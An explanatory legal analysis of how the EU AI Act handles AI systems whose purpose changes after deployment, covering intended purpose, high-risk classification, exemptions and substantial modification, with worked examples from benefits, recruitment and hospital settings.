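# Registering AI systems whose purpose changes after deployment

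## What registration and approval attach to, and how a purpose changes

Repurposing an AI system means using it, after deployment, for a purpose other than the one it was assessed or registered for. This may or may not involve changing the software. Public authorities repurposed databases long before chatbots existed, and critics call the gradual spread of uses function creep. General-purpose AI makes repurposing much easier, because the same chat assistant can summarise a letter and rank job applicants without being modified.

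Most AI rules apply at one moment, usually before release, when a company checks its system against the legal requirements, enters it in a register, or decides that a new model is safe enough to publish. Each of these steps relies on a description of the system at that time, including its purpose. If people later use the system for something else, the original check may no longer cover that use. Whether anyone has to check again depends largely on what the first check covered and who made the change.

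The main law here is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and divides responsibility mostly between providers and deployers. *Article 3*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the amended text, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a retailer that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

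The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks competently and fit into many products. *AI Act* (2025), a short briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that can itself serve many purposes, as a chat assistant does.

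Suppose a town council licenses a general-purpose assistant so its staff can summarise letters. The vendor is the provider and the council is the deployer. A year later, staff use the assistant to judge whether applicants qualify for housing benefit.

### Three checks and what each one covers

Registration lists a system, usually so that regulators and the public can find out that it exists and who is responsible for it. It does not test the system. The EU database, which the European Commission keeps under the AI Act, has two main kinds of entry, one for systems and one for their use by public authorities. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*, a provider must register itself and its system before release if the system is for one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. A public authority that plans to use such a system must select it in the database and register its own use.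 Private deployers have no such duty, but a passage of the Act's preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu leaves them free to register voluntarily.

Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section of the database closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. A provider must still register a system in a listed area even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71* essentially limits the database to high-risk systems in the listed areas and systems that providers have exempted. A chat assistant that its provider doesn't offer for any listed use is in neither group, so it has no entry.

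A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside assessment bodies currently deal with only one of the listed areas, biometrics, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026.

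The provider assesses a system together with its intended purpose, which is roughly the use the provider says it is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs against a competency profile. The tool's assessment covers that ranking task and is not evidence that the tool can pick managers.

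The unit assessed is different for AI in products that already need a safety check under other EU law, such as many medical devices. The provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI requirements added to it. The assessor evaluates the product, and the AI may be only one component of it.

Approval is a looser notion for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The AI Act does not license these models, and in practice the developer decides whether to release one after running its own tests. EU rules affect how it makes that decision. Developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance, commit to writing a Safety and Security Framework that describes how they assess and limit large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI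 Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one commitment in the code, identifies four responsibilities that a provider must allocate and describe in its framework: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

All of this concerns a model and what it can do. The Act defines systemic risk, the kind the code addresses, as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Parliament briefing similarly describes systems as regulated by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. A developer reviewing a model might therefore ask whether it could help someone build a weapon, but would not normally ask how a housing office uses it. The developer could hardly do so, since one model may be part of thousands of systems, each with its own users.

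### Risk levels and dates

How much checking an AI system needs under the Act depends on its risk level. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, which began on 2 August 2026 according to the Commission's timetable. Systems of minimal or no risk have almost no duties.

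A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways. Its provider may intend it for a use listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under EU product law. Under the AI Omnibus, high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The general start date had been 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed it mainly because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

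Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty, so that duty formally began on 2 August 2026. The duty probably covers little yet. According to a 2025 Council of the European Union document on the proposal that became the Omnibus, the article defining high-risk systems does not apply until its own section of the Act does. On that reading, no listed system counts as high-risk before December 2027.

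Because the levels follow uses, the same software can belong to different levels, even when its uses are similar. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples, a chatbot that gives a case handler facts about an applicant for healthcare benefits, such as age, is not subject to the high-risk rules, provided the case handler reviews the information before deciding. A chatbot that answers the case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits is high-risk, because the answers materially influence the decision. A single general-purpose assistant could be used for both.

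### Four ways a purpose changes

A deployed system can acquire a new purpose when its provider offers it for more uses, a deployer finds a new use for it, its data or outputs reach a new user, or an update or added tool enables it to do new work. Only some of these changes leave a technical trace, meaning a record in the software, its settings or its connections.

A provider can widen its offer without changing the software. For example, the provider of a meeting transcription tool could start advertising it to employers as a way to rate staff. The evidence of the change would then be in documents. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, so a provider can hardly widen its offer openly without creating some record of it, and an outsider could often find that record on the provider's website.

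When a deployer puts an unchanged system to a new use, as the town council's staff do, there may be no such document and no technical trace either. CERRE describes a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its employees. Personnel staff still rank job candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some then have it compare candidates by skills, experience and degrees. In another of the paper's examples, university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and then to generate sample solutions, which they refer to when grading students' answers manually. In both cases the use moves towards a high-risk area in small steps, without anyone installing or reconfiguring anything.

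The prompts may survive in logs if the vendor or the deployer keeps them, but someone would have to read them and recognise the new purpose. CERRE doubts that providers can do this. A provider that serves many customers through an API may find it impossible to monitor every use, and even one with few customers may see little of what they do with the system. This seems right as a description of ordinary commercial practice, though it also suits companies that would rather not have a duty to monitor.

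Some changes by deployers alter a system's settings but not its code or training data. The retailer with the applicant-ranking tool, for example, might use the vendor's controls to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. If the retailer instead starts using the tool for every job it advertises, even the settings may stay the same.

A new purpose can also arise from how others use a system's output. One of the European Commission's examples is a credit agency that computes scores and shares them with third parties, who use them to decide whether a person gets a loan, or access to housing, healthcare or a telephone contract. If the agency starts supplying landlords as well as banks, the scoring system works as it did before, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the new use. The transfer may leave evidence, such as a new data connection or data-sharing agreement,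 but a spreadsheet sent by email may leave very little.

CERRE gives a hospital example of such a flow. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its score feeds a second system, which suggests doses of anaesthetic, and a third, which monitors patients on the ward and sets tighter alarm thresholds for those with a high score. The provider of the first system then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. A high score now refers to a different patient population from the one on which the other vendors validated their products. The ward system may start to perform worse although nobody has changed it, and the only technical trace of the change is in another company's software.

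Updates and added tools are the easiest changes to trace. Examples include retraining a model on different data, connecting an assistant to outside tools or databases, rewriting the standing instructions that shape its answers, and changing its safety filters. Whoever makes such a change can normally see it in a version number, change log or configuration file, but the deployer may know less. For example, a vendor can replace the general-purpose model underneath a recruitment tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy may shift considerably while its interface looks the same.

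Such a trace shows a new ability, which is weaker evidence of a changed purpose than it may appear. If a vendor connects a council's assistant to the council's case files, the record of that connection does not establish whether staff then use the assistant to decide cases. The gap between ability and use is widest for agents, systems that plan and act through other software with some independence. CERRE points out that an agent with access to an organisation's internal systems may begin to contribute to a high-risk purpose as a step in a broader task, without anyone having deployed it for that purpose. Even if its logs showed every action, an investigator would find no decision to repurpose it because no one had made one.

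Real cases will often combine several of these changes. In the fullest version of CERRE's retail example, the personnel department uses its applicant-ranking tool to choose which existing employees to promote, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. A technical record would show the new data and the video feature, but the decision to use the tool for promotions would be in the department's own papers, if it was recorded at all.

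## How the intended purpose of a general-purpose system is decided

A new use is a change of purpose only if the system already had a different purpose, and under the AI Act the provider decides what that purpose is. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions the provider specifies. Only the provider's own documents and statements, including its advertising, count as evidence of this purpose, so how customers actually use the system does not affect it.

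Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require abuse. A manager who asks a meeting transcription tool which employee contributed least is misusing it in this sense. The provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse when managing risks, but the prospect of misuse does not make a system high-risk. If a vendor's documents consistently describe a letter-writing tool, the tool stays outside the high-risk category even if the vendor could guess that some benefits office will ask it to judge claims.

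Deciding the intended purpose of a system with one job is fairly mechanical, because the documents for a CV-screening tool will describe screening CVs. A general assistant's documents may list many uses or none. Read literally, a promise to help with any task at work covers ranking job applicants and deciding benefit claims, even if the vendor never considered those uses.

### The Commission's draft reading

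In paragraphs 10 to 14 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission asks providers to describe every context their system is meant for, leaving no ambiguity about its scope. If a provider presents a system as useful for a wide range of tasks and settings, and its materials neither restrict the system consistently nor rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose and classifies the system as high-risk. The Commission says this holds in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

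Under the Commission's wording, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning in effect promote those uses. Restrictions must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. The law firm Freshfields goes further, advising that merely asserting an exclusion in the terms of service is insufficient.

That leaves a gap where the other materials are only vague. For example, an assistant may be advertised for "any task" while its usage policy clearly bars decisions on hiring or benefits. The Commission counts usage policies and contracts among the relevant documents, which helps the provider, but an authority might still decide that the slogan covers the barred uses. The draft does not settle this case, which is probably common.

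The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a deadline of 2 February, and took comments until 23 July, a month longer than first planned. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so any changes to the draft are not yet known. The final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Article 80 directs authorities to use the guidelines when they check a provider's classification.

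### The dispute over exclusions

The main argument for the Commission's reading is that the provider controls how its system is described. A company that wants to stay out of the high-risk category can exclude high-risk uses and keep its advertisements, examples and manuals consistent with that exclusion. Without such a rule, a vendor could show personnel departments how to compare candidates, collect the revenue, and point to a clause excluding that use, which few customers read. The definition of intended purpose also supports the Commission, because legislators included sales materials and statements in it, so a contract clause is not the only evidence.

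In practice, if the exclusion works, the vendor has no duty to assess the system for the excluded use. Customers who go ahead anyway usually know much less than the vendor about how the system was built, and some will not realise that an assessment was needed.

The objection to this reading is that it makes most general assistants high-risk. A capable assistant can help with nearly every listed use, and its makers advertise that breadth. Yet the Commission describes the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate", covering only systems that pose a significant risk. That description is hard to reconcile with a rule that could cover an ordinary office assistant because its website describes its uses broadly.

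The wording of the Act gives the objection some support. Its definitions distinguish a system's intended purpose from foreseeable uses that the provider's documents do not cover, and the Commission restates this distinction in paragraph 10. But two paragraphs later, the Commission relies on what is feasible and foreseeable to decide what a provider intended. In explaining the AI Omnibus's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, the European Union lists systems intended to produce such images separately from systems where this is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and adequate safeguards are missing. This suggests that when legislators want foreseeability to count, they add it alongside intention.

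Article 25, which governs when someone else takes over a provider's duties, also supports this reading. It covers a person who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so legislators clearly expected such systems to exist. The article also gives exclusions some effect, because the original provider does not have to help whoever takes over if it expressly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

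None of this fully defeats the Commission's reading. Under the draft, a general-purpose system can still stay outside the category if its maker restricts it consistently, and Article 25 likewise requires the restriction to be explicit. The draft's weak point is its reference to foreseeability. The reference does little harm to the Act's scheme if it only helps authorities interpret documents that don't address the question. But if it lets them override a clear restriction because customers will predictably ignore it, the distinction between purpose and misuse largely disappears. The first interpretation fits the text better, and the final guidelines could confirm it in a sentence.

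How much the dispute matters depends on what high-risk status requires of providers. In its discussion of credit scores, the European Commission says that the compliance assessment of a system with several purposes should cover only the high-risk one. This helps the provider of a product with one listed use, but it helps much less if a general assistant's purpose includes every listed use that its materials don't exclude, from exam grading to asylum applications. The provider would then have to show adequate accuracy and human oversight for each.

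*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes two further burdens. A company that supplies both the general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it must meet both sets of obligations. A company that builds on someone else's model must prove compliance without full access to the technical information it needs. The researchers worked with a bank on a hypothetical recruitment system, which they chose because it was a hard case, so the difficulties may be smaller elsewhere. But a small vendor that resells a closed model as an office assistant would face much the same problem.

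### The Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) can exempt a system from high-risk status even if its purpose falls within a listed use. The provider assesses whether its own system qualifies. The exemption does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement. The rule also covers profiling of people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions cannot be exempt because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process.

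If there is no profiling, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for qualifies. Scoring documents, or labelling them useful and less useful, does not, because that is a judgement about their content.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. A writing assistant may polish a manager's promotion report once the manager has decided on the recommendation and the ratings. It may not propose a materially different conclusion.
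- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them. An authority can use such a system to compare finished eligibility checks with past practice, but the system must not suggest outcomes in live cases, and a person must properly review any discrepancy before the original decision changes.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment. Indexing and searching files count, as does pointing an official to the legal provisions that generally apply. A recommendation about a particular case does not.

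The Commission interprets all four conditions for the exemption narrowly, in light of the general requirement that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Adding a human reviewer is not enough, because the reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A provider also cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a system into harmless pieces. If several modules together influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system, and it applies the same rule to agents that complete a task through a chain of linked actions.

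Before release, a provider that claims the exemption must write down the system's intended purpose, why it falls within a listed use, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect, because systems for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually involve some profiling. The firm also expects customers to refuse to buy a system if they disagree with its provider's classification. That could be a useful check, though probably a weaker one when the customer is a small council than when it is a bank with a legal department.

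### When the provider classifies its system wrongly

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale, evaluates an exempted system when it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. It tests the system against the Article 6(3) conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If the exemption does not apply, the authority must require the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action within a set period. The provider faces fines if it misses the deadline or if the authority finds that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules.

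This procedure fits general assistants poorly. It applies to providers that have relied on the exemption and therefore have a written assessment and a register entry that an authority can examine. A vendor that says its assistant was never meant for any listed use has not claimed the exemption, so it has neither. An authority could still investigate under its general powers, but it would have to find the case some other way and then argue from the vendor's published materials.

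The Commission's AI Office supervises many of the best-known assistants. Under the AI Omnibus, it alone supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions for areas that have specialised supervisors. Organisations outside the group that only use such a system remain under national supervision. A national authority that finds a problem with the assistant itself can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. So in the town council's case, one authority might be responsible for the council and another for the product.

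### The housing-benefit assistant in two versions

The law is easiest to apply if the vendor sells the council a dedicated tool. The Act's preamble includes housing benefits among essential public benefits, and evaluating whether someone is eligible for them, or how much they should receive, is a listed use when a public authority does it or has it done. The European Commission excludes tax remission, so a tool that assessed requests for relief from a local tax would probably fall outside this entry, even if the same households also applied for housing benefits.

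In the first version, the tool only summarises claim files. The Commission's closest example is a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits. The Commission treats that system as within the listed use but exempt, because summarising is a narrow procedural and preparatory task and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The same reasoning should apply to housing claims. The vendor would document its assessment and register the tool, but neither the vendor nor the council would have the duties that come with high-risk systems.

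The tool would lose the exemption if its summaries began to mark claims as weak or sort them by likely entitlement, because it would then be evaluating cases. It would also lose the exemption if it flagged suspicious claims for a closer look. The Commission considers a system that flags suspicious sickness benefit claims to be high-risk, even though an official investigates each one, because the flag itself can lead to delay or refusal.

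The exemption also assumes that officials still consult the files. If they come to rely on the summaries alone, the reason for exempting the tool no longer applies, even though neither the software nor the vendor's assessment has changed.

The second version of the tool recommends who qualifies, so it is high-risk even if an official makes every final decision. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a system that recommends to an official whether to grant unemployment benefits. The exemption is unavailable because a recommendation on an individual case is not preparatory work, and because estimating someone's entitlement from their income and household details will usually be profiling. The vendor would need to complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool.

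Council staff can use the same general assistant to summarise letters and to judge claims, but its classification does not change when they switch tasks. The classification depends on how the vendor's materials presented the assistant at release. If they presented it as suitable for any office task and set no consistent limits, the Commission's draft reading would make it high-risk from release, even for a council that only ever used it to summarise letters. On that reading, a later move to judging claims would not be a change of purpose, because the vendor should have assessed that use before release.

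If every document clearly excluded decisions about individuals' benefits, the assistant would not be high-risk because of this use. Staff who asked it who qualifies for benefits would be acting outside its intended purpose, and the council might then have to take on a provider's duties itself. If the exclusion appeared only in the terms of service, while a case study on the vendor's website showed a housing office sorting claims, the exclusion would not count. To find out which case applies, the council would need the contract, the usage policy and a copy of the website as it stood at the time, which few buyers think to keep.

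## When a change makes a new system under the AI Act

After release, the provider must compare changes to a system with the documents that fix its intended purpose. Under the AI Act, some changes to a high-risk system legally make it a new system that needs its own conformity assessment. The Act calls such a change a substantial modification (Article 3(23)). The AI Omnibus did not change this definition or Article 43(4), which requires the new assessment. Both provisions are written for systems that have already been assessed. If a new use turns an unassessed general assistant into a high-risk system, a separate rule in Article 25 applies.

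### The test in Article 3(23)

A provider can work through the definition as a series of questions about any change made after release:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification, and the other questions don't arise.
2. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy? If so, it is substantial.
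3. Does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, it is substantial even if the system still meets every requirement.

When a high-risk AI system is substantially modified, Article 43(4), as originally enacted (European Union, 2024), requires a new conformity assessment, whether the modified system goes to new customers or stays with its current deployer. According to the preamble (European Commission, *Recital 128*), the modified system counts as a new AI system. If someone other than the provider made the change, Article 25 makes that person the provider. CERRE points out that a substantial modification could also take a system out of the high-risk category, which would end these duties.

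The preamble is stricter than the definition because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, while the definition requires an actual effect. The definition should prevail, since a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. In practice the difference may be small, because a provider that replaces its system's architecture will usually have to test the system to find out whether compliance is affected.

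The definition requires a change to the system, which makes it awkward to apply to repurposing. Suppose a council uses a tool to recommend who qualifies for housing benefit, with officials making the decisions, and later lets the recommendations take effect automatically. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists a move from supporting decisions to making them among the changes of purpose that require a new assessment. That is clearly right if the vendor releases a version that issues decisions. But if the council only tells officials to stop checking the recommendations, then on a literal reading neither the software nor its intended purpose has changed, because the vendor's documents define that purpose and they are the same as before.

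Recital 128 supports a broader reading, because it treats a system as new when its purpose changes and does not mention a technical change. CERRE also counts changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance. The broader reading is probably better, since otherwise a deployer could avoid reassessment by leaving the software unchanged, but the wording of the Act does not settle the matter.

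### Planned changes and continued learning

Some systems keep learning from new data after release. Article 43(4) exempts changes to such a system and its performance if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A provider can't list every future change, so in practice it has to set limits, such as a range within which accuracy may move. According to CERRE, changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because going beyond them could create new risks.

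Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation. Yearly retraining by staff fits that description less well, but the provider can still plan for it in the first assessment, and a planned change is not a substantial modification.

Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines how much reassessment will be needed later and who must do it. A broad assessment should cost more upfront, since the provider must show that the system would comply across the whole range of changes. However, providers assess most of the listed uses themselves, so often no outside body will check whether that range is too broad. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate every permissible change, especially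 for generative systems, and warns that providers may exploit vague rules to avoid reassessment.

It can also be unclear when a change takes place. Software companies often try an update on some of their users before giving it to everyone. CERRE notes that such a trial inside a high-risk system could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Real-world tests of high-risk systems have their own procedure, which involves a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people affected. A vendor that tries a new ranking model on some job applicants without telling them may therefore have modified its system before deciding whether to keep the new model.

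### Where the test comes from

The test derives from EU product safety law. The 2022 *Blue Guide*, a European Commission notice on how to apply EU product rules, treats a changed product as new if it meets three criteria, which CERRE sets out. First, the product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen. Third, someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that. The guide applies a similar test to software and treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

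The *Blue Guide*'s criteria apply together, so a new purpose makes a product new only if the hazard or risk also changes. Article 3(23) of the AI Act has no such condition, so a changed purpose is enough by itself. This makes the Act stricter about repurposing than the product law it borrows from.

Under the guide, a manufacturer doing a new assessment also need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. This would help a vendor that changes one component of a hiring tool, but it would probably help much less if the tool's purpose changes, because evidence about accuracy, training data and human oversight depends on that purpose.

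The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is one of two newer laws with a similar test. Under it, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Ferrario's summary of the test does not list a change of purpose as a separate ground. The regulation has mattered more for AI since July 2026, because the AI Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that retrains the AI safety component of an industrial robot will therefore probably have to apply the machinery test.

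The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, is closer to the AI Act. Under it, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose that the manufacturer assessed. The Commission's draft guidance on that law treats a software update as substantial, rather than routine, if it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The draft lists factors to consider, such as whether an update enables new attack scenarios or makes a known risk more likely, and gives worked examples of both kinds of update. CERRE values the draft mainly for its method. A similar list for hiring tools would need other factors, such as whether an update changes the error rate for a particular group of applicants.

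### The recruitment tool

In the fullest version of CERRE's retail example, the personnel department adds promotions, staff records and video analysis to a tool for ranking entry-level applicants. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification. Promotion is a separate entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, the vendor never trained or validated the model on the new data, and the video feature could change how well the tool performs. The variants are harder to judge because each involves only one kind of change.

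In one variant, the retailer uses the unchanged tool on external candidates for every job it advertises. CERRE considers a move from one listed use to another a substantial modification, but finds the law ambiguous where a purpose expands within one listed use, as it does here. The Act's text gives some support for reassessment. Article 3(23) refers to the intended purpose that the provider assessed, and Article 3(12) defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use. A tool assessed for entry-level jobs has not been shown to work for managers. But if every detail of context counted, hiring for a shop in a new town might require a new assessment. Much depends on how the vendor worded the intended purpose. If the vendor had assessed the tool for all retail jobs, the retailer's wider use would not change that purpose, although the vendor would have needed evidence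 for the harder jobs too.

In another variant, the personnel department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this and set limits on the shift, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the vendor did not, someone has to judge whether the shift affects compliance with the rules on accuracy and data. The retailer may lack the information to do so, since the vendor holds the original test results.

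The retailer might instead use the vendor's own settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The exemption depends on what the vendor foresaw in the conformity assessment, so building the controls is not enough. If the vendor tested only the default settings, a retailer that gives heavy weight to uninterrupted employment may produce rankings that the vendor never examined. A vendor could deal with this by testing a range of settings and preventing customers from going outside it.

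In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Unless the vendor planned the replacement in the first assessment, this looks like a substantial modification, since it is at least as fundamental as the change of operating system mentioned in Recital 128. The answer is less clear if the new model is better. The definition requires only that compliance is "affected", which could include improvement, but the *Blue Guide*'s emphasis on hazard and risk suggests that the concern is with changes for the worse. A model that is more accurate on average can still give worse results for some applicants, so the vendor would have to test it before it could rely on the improvement to argue that the change is not a substantial modification.

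CERRE asks the Commission to publish criteria for such cases, along with lists of changes that do and do not qualify. It also recommends that routine updates normally fall outside the rule. Several CERRE members, including Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE states that they are not responsible for the contents, but the recommendation on routine updates would suit companies that update their products constantly. It is still reasonable, because a provider that faces a new assessment for every update may delay fixing faults.

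The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 96* page, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, gives no deadline for them, though it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product law. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification among the topics planned for 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published these guidelines by early December.

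### A permitted update that disturbs other systems

CERRE's hospital example shows a weakness in assessing one system at a time. The anaesthetic and ward monitoring systems rely on another vendor's surgical risk score, and a fourth system uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges. Each system has its own assessment, and the risk score vendor's recalibration stays within its change plan.

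Under Article 3(23), the change to the first system is not a substantial modification, because the vendor planned it. Nobody has changed the other three systems, so the definition does not cover them. The hospital's care may still change considerably. Suppose the old version rated too many elderly patients as high-risk, and the new one rates some of them as low-risk. The ward system uses looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients to spare nurses unnecessary alarms, and its vendor validated those thresholds on patients the old version had rated low-risk. The new scores may be more accurate, but the ward system could now be slower to raise the alarm for some elderly patients.

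CERRE finds it unclear where the modification has occurred in a case like this, or how responsibility should be divided between the vendors and the hospital that connected their products. One could treat the whole chain as a single system, with the hospital as its provider, but the hospital may not have the technical information to assess it. A more modest option is for each vendor to check whether its system's inputs have changed as part of its monitoring after release. That only works if the first vendor tells the others about its update, and CERRE says the Act largely doesn't address how companies should notify each other of modifications.

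Updates that need no new assessment can also mislead the people who use a system. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. Surgeons at the hospital may have learned over several years that a certain score calls for extra caution. After the recalibration, the same score may mean something else, and a surgeon preparing for an operation is unlikely to have read the update notes.

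### Small changes that add up

A provider may also make many updates that are each too small to count as substantial. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants over 50 when its vendor first assesses it, and the vendor treats any rise of less than one percentage point as routine. Six updates that each add 0.8 points would raise the rate to 14.8%, though no single update would reach the limit.

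A vendor that compares each update with the previous version may never find a substantial modification, but if it compares each update with the version it assessed, the second update exceeds the limit because the rate has risen by 1.6 points. Article 3(23) supports comparison with the assessed version, because it refers to the initial conformity assessment and to the purpose that the provider assessed. However, it also describes a substantial modification as "a change", in the singular, so vendors could argue for judging updates one by one. CERRE suggests periodic reviews as a possible safeguard against this kind of drift.

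The same can happen to a system's purpose. A retailer might extend the ranking tool from shop assistants to supervisors, store managers and finally head office staff. Each step looks minor, but head office work has little in common with the entry-level work for which the vendor assessed the tool.

### When an updated system is still the same system

The Act describes when a system becomes new, but not what keeps an updated system the same. Ferrario offers an answer drawn from the philosophy of artefacts, which deals with questions such as whether a ship remains the same after its planks are replaced. On this view, an AI system persists between two dates if its function, trustworthiness profile and trustworthiness level stay the same. The function is what the system is built to do. The profile is the set of requirements it must meet in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability.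 The level is a grade for how well it meets them overall.

Ferrario and Hatherley express the level as T(t) = L(m(t)), where m(t) is the list of measurements at time t, one for each requirement in the profile, and L assigns each possible list one of a fixed number of grades. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only requirement, and the boundaries between three grades are at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.91 leaves the grade unchanged, but a further fall to 0.89 lowers it. Because the boundaries are fixed, a long series of small declines will eventually cross one, whichever version the provider compares with the next.

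Ferrario applies these criteria to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers also make changes. The provider says it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's criteria, the new constraints and explanations change the profile, so it is no longer the same system unless the provider had specified those changes in advance.

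The criteria give mixed results for the recruitment tool. Using it for promotions changes its function, so it becomes a new system, in line with CERRE's view. Routine retraining changes neither the function nor the profile, so the tool remains the same system if the grade holds. This answer is clearer than Article 3(23)'s, provided that someone has set the boundaries. The extension to all jobs is no easier to judge than before, because a function can be described more or less precisely, as Ferrario accepts. The tool keeps its function if this is described as ranking candidates, but not if it is described as ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs.

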